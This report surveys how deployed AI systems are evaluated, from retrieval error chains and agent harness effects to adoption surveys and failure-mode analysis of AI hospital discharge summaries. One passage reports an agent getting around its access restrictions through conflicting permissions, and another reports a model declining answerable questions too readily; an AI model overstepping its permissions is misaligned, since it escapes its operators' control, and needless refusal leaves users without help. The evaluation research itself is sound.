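# Evaluating AI systems in deployment and finding failure modes before designing tests

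## What a deployed AI system is and what can be tested

Evaluating an AI system in deployment means checking whether a product built around artificial intelligence does its job for the people who use it, in the conditions where they use it. This is different from evaluating an AI model, though people often confuse the two. The model is the trained network that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. The system is the complete product, which includes the model, its instructions, data, tools, filters and screen, and the people who act on what the screen shows. Published scores are mostly reported under a model's name, even though hospitals, law firms and shops use whole systems.

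*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) illustrates the difference between a model and the system that contains it with a car that parks itself. The car may still be unsafe even if its object-recognition network scores well, because it also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles. A text-only product is also a model inside a larger system, though this is harder to see.

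### One question, from start to finish

Suppose an electronics shop puts an assistant on its website. A customer writes that she opened the headphones she bought three weeks ago and asks whether she can still return them. The shop takes back unopened goods for 30 days and opened headphones for 14, so the right answer is no.

Before the customer's question reaches the model, the software adds the shop's standing instructions, which are to answer only about orders and returns, stay polite, and send anyone with a faulty product to the phone line. It then searches the shop's help pages and picks out a few passages that look relevant. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, because the model receives the search results before it answers. The software combines the instructions, passages and question into one long text, dropping whatever does not fit, and the model drafts a reply.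 A filter checks the draft for things the shop never wants to send, such as personal data, and the rest appears on the screen. The customer then gives up, phones, or pays the postage and sends the headphones off. A cautious shop might put a human in the loop by having an employee approve each reply before it goes out.

The full record of such an exchange, including the passages the search returned, is a trace. Without one, it is hard to tell why a reply was wrong. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes three ways a document-search system can lose an answer: the search misses the right passage, the packing step drops it, or the model receives the passage and still answers wrongly. The customer sees the same bad reply in each case, and a single accuracy figure counts all three alike, but they need different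 fixes. For instance, fetching more passages can help the search find the right one but make it harder for the model to answer correctly.

### What a model benchmark measures

A benchmark is a public set of tasks with a fixed scoring method for comparing models. For the shop, a relevant benchmark might consist of a few thousand questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. The score would measure how well a model answers questions when it is given the right page. It would not cover the shop's own instructions, help pages, search engine or filter, or what the customer does next.

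The software around the model can move a score a long way. The best evidence comes from agents, which are systems in which a model takes a series of actions with tools. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected results on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, scored 45.9% in a standard software wrapper and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Six leading models in the standard wrapper all fell within 4.9 points of each other. Changing the wrapper therefore moved the score about twice as far as changing the model. (The six were close in strength to begin with, and a much weaker model would have widened the spread.)

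*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested four models in each of four wrappers on the same tasks. The model MiniMax M3 solved 31% of a set of software tasks in the wrapper DeepAgents and 63% in OpenCode. The ranking of models also depended on the wrapper. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 in one wrapper and lost to it by thirty points in another. A run can also end normally, with output that a grader can use, and still fail the task. On a set of multi-day workflow tasks, all 400 of Kimi K2.7's runs in one wrapper ended this way, but the model scored 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, only 88% of its runs ended this way, but it scored 70.

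The same experiment gives a rough idea of reliability, meaning how consistently a system works over repeated use and ordinary variation in conditions, because every pairing attempted every task four times. MiniMax M3 in OpenCode averaged 63% on the software tasks but solved 82% of them at least once, so a buyer who saw only the best of four demonstrations would greatly overestimate it.

A returns assistant does much less than a coding agent, so its wrapper may matter less, and the SWE-bench Pro argument explicitly covers only long tasks. But *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* offers some evidence from outside coding. It examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that benchmark success is a weak guide to usefulness. Documented cases can show that this mismatch happens, but not how often.

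Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, propose tying every claim to the level at which its evidence was gathered, whether the model, the single response, the interaction with a user or the deployment. In their test of three models, covering 180 transcripts, the same checking instructions raised one model's support for verification to the maximum and left another's unchanged. Anyone who switches models therefore cannot assume that their old instructions will still work. They also cannot always test the model alone, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings of new systems, and the parts may not be separable (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026).

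### Failure, hazard and loss

Safety engineers' vocabulary for what goes wrong applies fairly well to the shop. Ladkin quotes the engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines a failure as the inability of a system or component to perform its intended function for a specified time under specified conditions. If the assistant tells the customer that she can return her opened headphones, it has failed. The failure mode is the specific way it failed, which here was applying the rule for unopened goods to an opened product. The cause might be that the search ranked the general returns page above the page about headphones. The immediate effect is a false reply.

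Whether an event is a cause or an effect depends on which level of the system the analyst is examining. BSI's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), a British edition of an engineering standard, notes that the effect of a failure at one level may be the cause of a failure at the next. Here, the search returns the wrong page, which contributes to the model's error. That error leads to the false reply, which contributes to the customer's trip to the post office.

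A loss is the harm itself. In this case, the customer loses her postage and the shop may lose her business. The sample list of losses in the standard handbook on the subject, which Eclipse reproduces in its software documentation, ranges from loss of life to loss of customer satisfaction. A hazard comes before the loss. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions. In the shop, the hazard is that a customer has received a wrong return deadline. If she checks the policy page before posting the parcel, there was still a hazard, but it caused no loss.

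A loss can also occur when no component has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-hire firm in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars would not start on arrival, although every device had worked as intended. The shop's system could fail in a similar way. Its instructions send customers with faulty goods to the phone line, but its filter deletes phone numbers to protect privacy, so customers are told to call without being given the number. Testing the instructions and the filter separately would not reveal this problem.

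### Combining the errors of the parts

Suppose the shop has measured its two main components. The search finds the right document for 90% of questions, and the model answers correctly from the right document 85% of the time. Both happen for 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of questions. Nearly one question in four therefore goes without a correct answer, even though neither component's error rate looks alarming on its own.

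That figure assumes that a wrong document always gives a wrong answer. Let *b* stand for the share of questions the model gets right after the search has failed. Then

share correct = (0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × *b*)

and 76.5% is only the case where *b* is zero. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, measured something close to *b* for the leading models of that time, on public question sets. Those models answered correctly 35–62% of the time even when the documents did not contain enough to settle the question. Some of the questions had yes-or-no answers, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases the model had the fact from its training, or the documents supplied a missing link. Putting 35% and 62% into the formula raises the system's accuracy to 80.0% and 82.7%. The shop should probably expect less than that, since few models will have picked up the return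 rules of one small retailer in training.

The assumption also affects what to improve. Improving the search from 90% to 95% adds 4.25 points if *b* is zero but only 1.75 points if *b* is 50%. Improving the model's reading from 85% to 90% adds 4.5 points either way.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, measured the whole chain on real documents. They wrote questions with the help of a language model, averaged scores over nine search methods, and counted a search as successful only if the first ten results contained everything needed. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini answered the questions.

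| Documents | Search found everything needed | Final answer right | Right with no documents at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.9% | 80.8% | 73.7% |
| Company financial filings | 42.5% | 55.9% | 42.3% |
| US federal law | 34.8% | 45.8% | 26.1% |
| Patents | 60.6% | 58.4% | 25.0% |

On financial filings, the system answered correctly more often than its search succeeded. Even if the model had answered correctly after every successful search, it must also have done so after at least 23% of the unsuccessful ones, so *b* was well above zero. On patents, the system answered correctly less often than its search succeeded, because the model made poorer use of technical passages. On questions it could not answer unaided, it was right after 71% of successful searches, compared with 82–83% for filings and law.

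The Wikipedia row does not show perfect reading, although it appears to. When the search results were incomplete, the model correctly answered only 9.6% of the questions it could answer without searching. Cho and Lee attribute this to the model being too quick to decline to answer.

A percentage of right answers doesn't distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly. In the shop's case, "please phone us" takes a few minutes of an employee's time, while a false yes costs the customer her postage. Giving a model documents can lead it to answer wrongly instead of declining. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, declined every question when it had no documents and 18.6% of them when it had some.

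Multiplication also depends on more basic conditions. Leveson and Thomas list several that must hold before engineers can combine separate measurements of components, including that each part behaves the same alone as in the whole and that no feedback loops connect the parts. The shop therefore has to measure the 85% on questions where its own search succeeds, using the passages of mixed quality that the search returns, because a figure from a benchmark with cleaner passages may not transfer.

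Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes a case in which the high accuracy of individual models did not carry over to the system built from them. The PeopleLens is a set of smart glasses that tells blind children who is near them. Its developers combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image with a face-recognition model that had a record of more than 90% accuracy. On realistic images, where people did not always face the camera, the system recognised 10% of them. Wearers could correct a missed identification by looking up from someone's chest to the face, but the names of people who had already left confused them. The developers therefore paid special attention to false identifications that lasted three frames or more, which an accuracy score for either model would not have singled out.

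### Finding failures and testing for them

A test can only count the failures somebody thought to look for. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the subject of the international standard *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (IEC, 2018), analysts go through the parts or steps of a system, list how each might fail and with what effect, and usually score the entries to set priorities. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lays out system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in four steps. Analysts start from unacceptable losses and look for unsafe actions and missing feedback across the whole system, including its operators and managers. In error analysis, somebody reads traces of the system's real behaviour, notes what went wrong and groups the notes into failure modes. The shop could begin FMEA or STPA while its assistant was still being designed, but would need conversations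 to read before it could begin error analysis.

Testing usually starts with a test set, a fixed collection of inputs with expected results or criteria for judging the replies. The shop might write 300 questions about returns and have employees grade the answers, or use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the system's outputs and whose grading also needs checking. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the assistant fail, for example by talking it into a refund. The shop might then run a silent trial, in which the assistant drafts replies to live questions while employees keep answering customers without seeing the drafts. This tests the assistant on questions real people ask, including their spelling mistakes. Because customers never see the drafts, a silent trial cannot show what they would do with the replies.

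A controlled trial can show whether the assistant changes how many returns end in a dispute. The shop gives the assistant to some customers at random, leaves the others with the old service, and compares the two groups. After release, the shop keeps checking samples of traces, complaints and refused parcels, because its policies and its customers' questions will change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the more general point that testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure mode.

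### Lessons from cars, aircraft and medicines

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that AI evaluation should borrow from the older fields of transport, aerospace and drug testing. They want measures that track real-world performance, steady revision of those measures, and institutions with the money and authority to do the testing.

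Drug safety shows how testing before and after release fit together. Manufacturers test medicines in stages before selling them, and then doctors, patients and manufacturers report side effects, some of which appear only once many people take the drug. Reports to a US database helped uncover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Car safety shows how measures get revised. Early efforts concentrated on bad drivers, but later ones turned to seatbelts and the car's "crashworthiness", which in Europe came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

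Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of the interaction between people and the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Those shares may well have risen since. Cost also makes evaluation difficult. Running one broad set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone.

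The comparison with medicines is imperfect, mainly because developers often design generative AI for open-ended use. A drug trial starts with a particular condition and dose, even though people also take drugs for purposes their makers never intended. Evaluators of a general-purpose assistant have no such starting point, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to define what to measure. The shop's assistant falls between the two. Its instructions limit it to orders and returns, which gives evaluators a list of things to check, but customers can type anything, and the model can produce an answer to most of it.

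## How far testing problems limit the use of AI systems

People who work on evaluation often claim that organisations limit their use of AI because they cannot show that the complete system works in their own setting. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that unreliable performance outside benchmarks has stalled deeper adoption, and that businesses will trust AI enough to use it at scale only once evaluation improves. Both lead organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they have an interest in others accepting this argument.

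The claim covers two decisions. The electronics shop might decide not to have an assistant at all, or it might put one on its website that only explains the returns policy, leaving refunds to employees. Poor testing could lead to either decision, but evidence that it leads to one is only weak evidence that it leads to the other.

People can also easily confuse poor testing with poor performance. If the shop tries its assistant on 300 real questions, finds that it gets a quarter of them wrong and drops it, the test worked and the assistant wasn't good enough. The claim that testing problems limit use is about cases where the assistant may be good enough but nobody can tell. In practice the two problems overlap, because a system that succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next takes more testing to judge.

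### What teams with working agents do

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that organisations already use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, of which 14 had an agent in full production and 6 were in the final stage of a pilot. The agents did work such as processing insurance claims, exploring chemical data and diagnosing faults in online services. The researchers also ran an online survey. They received 306 valid responses and kept the 86 that described a system in production or pilot. Every survey question was optional, so some of the best-known figures are based on few answers.

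| Finding | Share | Answers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Team works without a test set | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |
| People check the system's outputs | 74% | 23 of 31 survey answers |
| An LLM judge grades the outputs | 52% | 16 of 31 |
| Agent runs at most about ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 41 of 60 |
| Agent runs fewer than five steps | 47% | 28 of 60 |
| Employees are the main users | 52% | 35 of 67 |
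| Technical performance is the hardest challenge | 38% | 11 of 29 |

The 15 teams without a test set still evaluated their agents by comparing versions on live users (A/B testing), collecting feedback and monitoring the system in use. Of the other five, one wrote a test set from scratch with expert answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

Respondents could name several evaluation methods, and 39% combined human checking with an LLM judge. The 74% figure therefore shows how common human checking is, but doesn't support Pan and colleagues' description of these teams as depending mainly on it. In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also had people review outputs. In two of these teams, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

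With 31 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and this sample was not random. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional networks and through events and courses on AI agents, many of them at Berkeley. They advise readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence about how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

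Pan and colleagues summarise the result in the last row of the table by saying that reliability is the top challenge, but the category that respondents ranked also included speed, scale and computing resources. Testing before deployment belonged to another category, "System Integration and Validation", which fewer respondents ranked first.

A bigger problem is that the study included only systems that had reached at least a pilot. Its main results leave out agents that teams abandoned because they could not test them, so it cannot show how often testing problems keep a system out of use altogether. However, 15 teams in the study went ahead without a test set, which counts against the strongest version of the claim.

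Pan and colleagues also report results for all survey responses, including those about prototypes, research projects and retired systems. Agents in this wider group ran for more steps before a person intervened. The researchers conclude that teams deliberately tighten control as they approach deployment. That is plausible, but people also have less reason to interrupt a research prototype, because nobody depends on its output.

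### How teams narrow what an agent may do

Teams that cannot test an agent thoroughly can still deploy it if they limit the damage its mistakes can do. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in a running online service. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. A wrong diagnosis wastes the engineer's time but cannot take the service down. The team therefore only has to show that the reports are worth reading, which is much easier than showing that the agent can safely make repairs by itself.

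Three other teams let the agent make changes, but only in an isolated copy of the real system. One agent, which updates old code, writes and tests its changes there, and the new code goes into the live system only after it passes software checks.

Even more teams, 16 of the 20, used fixed workflows. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change the goal or the order. A fixed order also gives evaluators a short list of steps to check, whereas an agent that plans its own steps can fail in ways nobody has listed.

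Many teams also release an agent to employees before customers, because an employee's colleagues can catch a mistake before it reaches anyone outside the company. However, 40% of systems in the survey mainly served external customers, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had built agents for outside businesses. Agents used by outsiders tended to have tighter limits, such as a fixed set of documents to search and required human approval at critical steps.

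The restrictions can fail too, so a team that relies on them in place of a test still has to check that they work. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, and found that the agent could get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

It is hard to say how much of this caution comes from weak testing. Pan and colleagues directly link the two for seven of the 20 teams, which relied on expert review because their evaluations had gaps and they were still building test sets. In five teams, the agent made more errors as tasks became more complex, which is a problem with the agent itself. In five, older software and its security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do. These groups overlap. Teams also capped the number of steps because long runs were slow and the agents' plans were unpredictable. Better tests would help with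 some of these problems, but they would not make an agent faster or connect it to older software.

### Why the tests are hard to build

Little public test data exists for many regulated kinds of work, so teams have to pay experts to write cases and supply the right answers. Two of the interviewed teams spent months collecting and labelling data. Customisation makes this worse. One company builds automated communication services for clients that each have their own tools and local style of dialogue, so a test set for one client is not much use for the next. Similarly, a test set for a returns assistant built around a 14-day limit on opened headphones would mark correct answers wrong at a shop that allows 30 days.

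For some tasks, nobody knows the right answer when the agent gives its output. The team behind the insurance agent learns of mistakes after money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Coding is unusual because a developer can compile a program and run its tests soon after the agent writes it. Pan and colleagues suggest that this difference may affect what organisations choose to build. Of 66 respondents, 80% wanted their agent to increase productivity, which a team can measure by timing the work, and only 12% wanted it to reduce risk, which takes much longer to measure.

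Even comparing an agent with the old way of working can be difficult. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human staff, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. One human resources agent replaced a mixture of people and software whose combined performance would have been hard to isolate.

A finished test set also needs upkeep, because switching models can disrupt a team's evaluations as well as its instructions. One team kept old models running alongside their replacements for this reason.

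Teams in several fields have worked around these problems in a similar way. They start with a small set of questions and agreed answers, release the agent, collect real interactions, and have experts turn some of them into new test cases. A narrow release is therefore partly a way to build the test. From six months of supervised replies, the shop could learn which questions its customers ask and write test cases, most of which it could not have written in advance. It would then have much better grounds for deciding whether to let the assistant issue refunds.

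### What businesses say holds them back

In surveys, ordinary businesses report other obstacles. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. Only 16% used AI and another 5% planned to. Asked what had prevented adoption, 71% of businesses said they had not identified a use for it and 60% said they lacked skills or knowledge. Far fewer cited unclear regulation (28%), cost (23%) or ethical concerns (22%).

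None of the answers in DSIT's published results mentions testing or reliability, so the survey was unlikely to find that testing was a common barrier, even if it was one. Still, a lack of better tests is probably not what holds back a firm that sees no use for AI.

Part of the skills problem may be difficulty testing AI tools. In follow-up interviews with 100 of the businesses, DSIT's researchers found that limited knowledge made it hard for firms to evaluate or pilot AI tools. Several firms without plans to adopt AI wanted to see it work in a business like theirs first.

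In the same 100 interviews, most businesses said that their concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed deployment, which seems to contradict the claim about testing. There were a few exceptions. One firm postponed a purchase until the product became more reliable. A transport firm tried out cameras that were supposed to detect people and moving objects around its lorries. It had no trouble testing them in its own setting, but it found them unreliable and did not install any more.

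DSIT's survey had a response rate of 9%, and it did not target health, education or public administration. It provides very little evidence about hospitals, where a wrong output can do far more harm than in an office.

The UK's Office for National Statistics reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. In the same survey, 41% reported no barriers to adoption in the previous three months. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers among the rest, reaching about 18% in firms with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% of firms cited cost, depending on their size. The survey had over 38,000 respondents but left out finance as well as public health and education.

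That growth is hard to explain if firms were waiting for proof that AI worked before using it. Many seem to start without much formal evidence. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 17% of businesses using AI had no policy on it. DSIT found that 84% of AI users applied at least some human input or checking to the outputs, but in the interviews only a few firms had a set procedure, and usually the person who had asked for the text read it through.

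The ONS found that only 10% of the firms using AI used it extensively. Weak testing might be one reason, but firms may also have no further uses for it, and the survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Finance, where mistakes cost more

Complaints about testing are much more prominent in finance. In April 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, proposed AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI in live markets with the regulator's support. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. Many firms said that their trial projects showed technical merit and then stalled, which they called "Proof of Concept (PoC) paralysis". They blamed problems such as regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills.

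The respondents also had trouble deciding when a system was ready. They were unsure whether 90% accuracy was enough or they should wait for 95%, and whether the system had to match or outperform the employees who do the job now. One firm said that colleagues expected near-perfection even from a system that already did better than a person reasonably could. These questions are about how much error a firm should accept, so a better test would not settle them, but a firm can hardly begin to answer them without knowing the error rate.

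Respondents were most worried about uses such as credit decisions, financial advice and fraud detection, where a small deviation can do disproportionate harm to a customer. Some said that firms tended to use only in-house models because outside suppliers would not disclose enough for a proper evaluation. This is some of the most direct evidence that testing problems change what firms use.

The responses do not represent the financial industry, though. Only 15 of the 67 came from regulated firms, and the rest came from consultancies, technology suppliers, universities and others, some of which sell AI governance services. All the respondents were replying to a proposal about testing. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported similar views at an FCA workshop, where participants said boards needed "hard proof of testing" before approving new AI products.

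A broader survey gives some support to the idea that testing problems limit the use of AI. Daizy's *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services 2024*, a summary of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), reports that firms rated the safety, security and robustness of models as the largest non-regulatory constraint, ahead of a shortage of talent. Yet 75% of the same firms already used AI, so the constraint evidently had not kept most of them from starting.

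The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 628 financial firms, AI suppliers and regulators. Of the financial firms, 70% named unreliable outputs as a leading risk, but 81% were adopting AI at some level. The main constraints on adoption were data quality, talent and old computer systems. Four of the five most common uses were in the back office, although 74% of firms were at least piloting AI for customer support.

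### The case for outside assurance

The British government thinks that independent checks would make firms more willing to adopt AI. It uses the term "assurance" for measuring how trustworthy a system is and communicating the result. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) argues that outside specialists can verify a system and supply skills that the firm using it lacks, which should increase confidence and, in turn, adoption and economic growth.

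The roadmap describes four obstacles. Buyers cannot easily tell a good assurance provider from a bad one, and no accredited body issues the existing certificates. Providers struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, law and governance. The firms they examine may refuse to share information for commercial reasons. New AI capabilities require new testing methods, which few organisations have the incentive to fund.

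In response, the government planned a consortium to write a code of ethics, define the necessary skills, and work out what information each kind of check requires. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, but judged the market and its technical standards too immature. The plan did not cover certifying AI products, so a buyer would at best learn that a qualified person had examined the system.

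Outside checks would help most where a small buyer cannot question a large supplier. DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), a research article from a forum of UK regulators, found that smaller firms mostly buy their generative AI and are less likely to insist on information about its limits. Some of the businesses DSIT interviewed wanted a list of approved tools with a good reputation.

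But the roadmap offers little evidence that confidence leads to adoption. It forecasts that the assurance market could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". In that forecast, adoption increases demand for assurance, whereas the roadmap's main argument is that assurance increases adoption. Both could be true, but only evidence for the second would justify the policy as a way to increase adoption.

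An outside assessor would also face the difficulties Pan and colleagues found, including missing data, different requirements for each client and slow feedback. Any useful assessment has to involve the organisation that will use the system. Singapore's pilot scheme, which began in February 2025, pairs testers with such organisations. Similarly, an FCA official defined the system under test in AI Live Testing to include its deployment context, its governance and the human in the loop, according to QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA's live AI testing push in UK*.

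### First use, autonomy and stakes

There is stronger evidence that testing problems limit autonomy and high-stakes use than that they stop organisations from using AI at all. AI use among UK firms nearly tripled in under three years, and the firms that did not use it mostly said they had no use for it or lacked the skills. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed deployed an agent without a test set. Testing problems may well have stopped some first uses in health care and other fields, but the business surveys left out those fields and so don't measure how many.

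Some teams describe how they restricted their agents' autonomy and why. Seven of them relied on expert review while their test sets were incomplete, and others kept their agents away from live systems or customers. DRCF's interviewees also described starting with internal uses before moving to public ones, to manage risk and to learn. Wider surveys are consistent with these accounts but do not prove them. In DSIT's survey, 32% of firms using or planning to use agentic AI reported significant barriers to implementing it, compared with 18% for text generation. The question did not cover what the barriers were, and DSIT's definition of agentic AI included self-driving vehicles and software that automates routine office tasks. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, but more than half of those were still at the pilot stage.

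Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people told researchers about their own decisions. DRCF concluded that much of the real delay in adoption is organisational, and a manager who dislikes a project can delay it by asking for more testing. A stronger study would give some organisations a good test of their system and see whether they then let it do more than similar organisations that had no such test. AI Live Testing comes closest, since participating firms get help with evaluation before deciding how widely to deploy. The FCA scheduled a second group of firms to begin testing in April 2026 and has promised to publish an evaluation. However, the firms applied to take part, and the scheme has no comparison group.

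## Hospital discharge summaries: listing and scoring possible failures

When a patient goes home from hospital, the ward sends the family doctor (GP) a discharge summary. It gives the diagnosis, the treatment, the medicines the patient should now take and anything the GP needs to follow up. Writing one can mean reading weeks of notes, so it is an obvious job for a language model. But the GP may have no other account of the stay, so a mistake in the summary can easily carry over into the patient's later care.

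*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of research on AI summaries of medical text, found that only six studies (20%) had analysed failures and only one had examined risks to patients. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, addressed this gap by adapting failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to discharge summaries at the Geneva University Hospitals. The US armed forces set out the method in a 1949 procedures document, which they revised in 1980, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Ford introduced the method to the car industry in the 1970s.

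The Geneva team used a variant of FMEA called FMECA. The added C stands for criticality, the ranking of failure modes by importance. FMEA usually includes scoring too, so the two methods overlap in practice.

### From a process map to a list of priorities

The analysts first map the process. Suppose a hospital's system collects a patient's records, puts as many as will fit into the model's input, and has the model draft a summary. A ward doctor then checks and signs the summary before the hospital sends it. The analysts fill in a table for this process, one step at a time.

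| Step | Possible failure mode | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software collects the records | It misses a prescription that changed that morning | The patient goes back to the old dose |
| Software packs them into the model's input | A note from early in the stay does not fit | The model never receives the report of a drug reaction |
| Model drafts the summary | It presents a suspected diagnosis as confirmed | The GP treats a disease the patient does not have |
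| Ward doctor checks and signs | The doctor does not compare the draft with the records | Earlier errors go out under a signature |
| Hospital sends the summary | It goes into another patient's file | Two patients have misleading records |

The team also records possible causes, then gives each failure mode three scores, here from 1 to 5. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure happens, and detectability is how likely somebody is to notice it in time. By convention, a high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice, so a high number is bad on all three scales. The team uses the scores to decide what to fix first, makes the changes, and scores the entries again.

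Mapping the whole process matters because some failures leave no trace in the text. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) studied an NHS pilot of an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. They collected data from 45 people and watched 16 hours of consultations. Many clinicians had already been using separate tools and pasting the notes into patients' records by hand, which created safety risks. Even an accurate note can be pasted into the wrong record. Clinicians also had to change how they spoke so that the scribe would capture their reasoning, and a reviewer who only compared the note with the recording would miss any reasoning left unspoken.

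The list is limited by the knowledge of the people who write it. CSIRO also warns that FMEA works upwards from individual failures and is poorly suited to complex failures that involve the whole system.

### The Geneva study

Eight experts from several disciplines identified 14 failure modes by reviewing the literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into categories. They also adapted the three scores into five-point scales. Reviewers then applied the framework to 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had written from the real records of four patients.

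The reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds, which tested the framework more than the model. If two reviewers disagree about whether a summary contains a failure, or how serious it is, their scores reflect the reviewers more than the summary. Agreement improved between the rounds, and by the second it was moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present and good on severity and detectability. The reviewers rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of a standard questionnaire.

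These results suggest that clinicians can learn to use the framework fairly consistently, but consistency may have improved either because the definitions became clearer or because the reviewers picked up one another's habits. Testing a new group at another hospital would help distinguish between the two. Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong, and another panel might not have listed the same 14 failure modes.

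The study is much weaker evidence of how often summaries fail. Its 36 summaries cover four patients, an average of nine each, so a failure that appears nine times might come from one confusing record. Problems specific to pregnancy or a three-month stay, for example, might not appear at all.

The study also does not show whether the summaries affect patients. A severity score is a reviewer's opinion of what could happen if somebody relied on the summary. To find out whether the summaries harm people, researchers would have to follow patients after discharge and compare them with similar patients whose doctors wrote the summaries.

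### The risk priority number and its critics

The traditional way to set priorities is to multiply the three scores into a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

On five-point scales, this runs from 1 to 125. Here are two invented entries for the hospital's system.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary omits a life-threatening drug allergy | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
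| Summary repeats the patient's history under two headings | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |

Both failures score 20, although the first may kill somebody and the second wastes a GP's time. Nine combinations of scores give 20, and the 125 possible combinations produce only 30 different numbers.

The mathematical objection to multiplying the scores is that they are ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplication only makes sense if it is. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the reviewers' judgements equally well and could give a different result.

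Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, provide a real example of such a choice. Four doctors rated the errors of AI scribes from 1 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fatal"), and the researchers added up the ratings in two ways. One used the average rating *w* as it stood. The other used e^*w* − e, which turns a 2 into 4.67 and a 5 into about 146, on the grounds that a few serious errors may matter more than many small ones. Putting these weights into the table in place of severity gives 146 × 1 × 4 = 584 for the allergy and 4.67 × 5 × 2 = 46.7 for the repeated history. The tie becomes a ratio of more than twelve to one, although nobody has changed their mind about anything. (Draper and colleagues used the weights only for severity, and note that a full risk assessment would also have to include probability.)

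The occurrence scores can distort the result in the other direction. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into five bands of likelihood, from under 1% of notes to over 90%. An error in the top band is at least 90 times as common as one in the bottom band, but multiplying the ranks counts it as only five times as common. Using real frequencies would greatly raise the repeated history's score relative to the other failure's. An RPN of 20 for both therefore doesn't mean that the two risks are even roughly equal.

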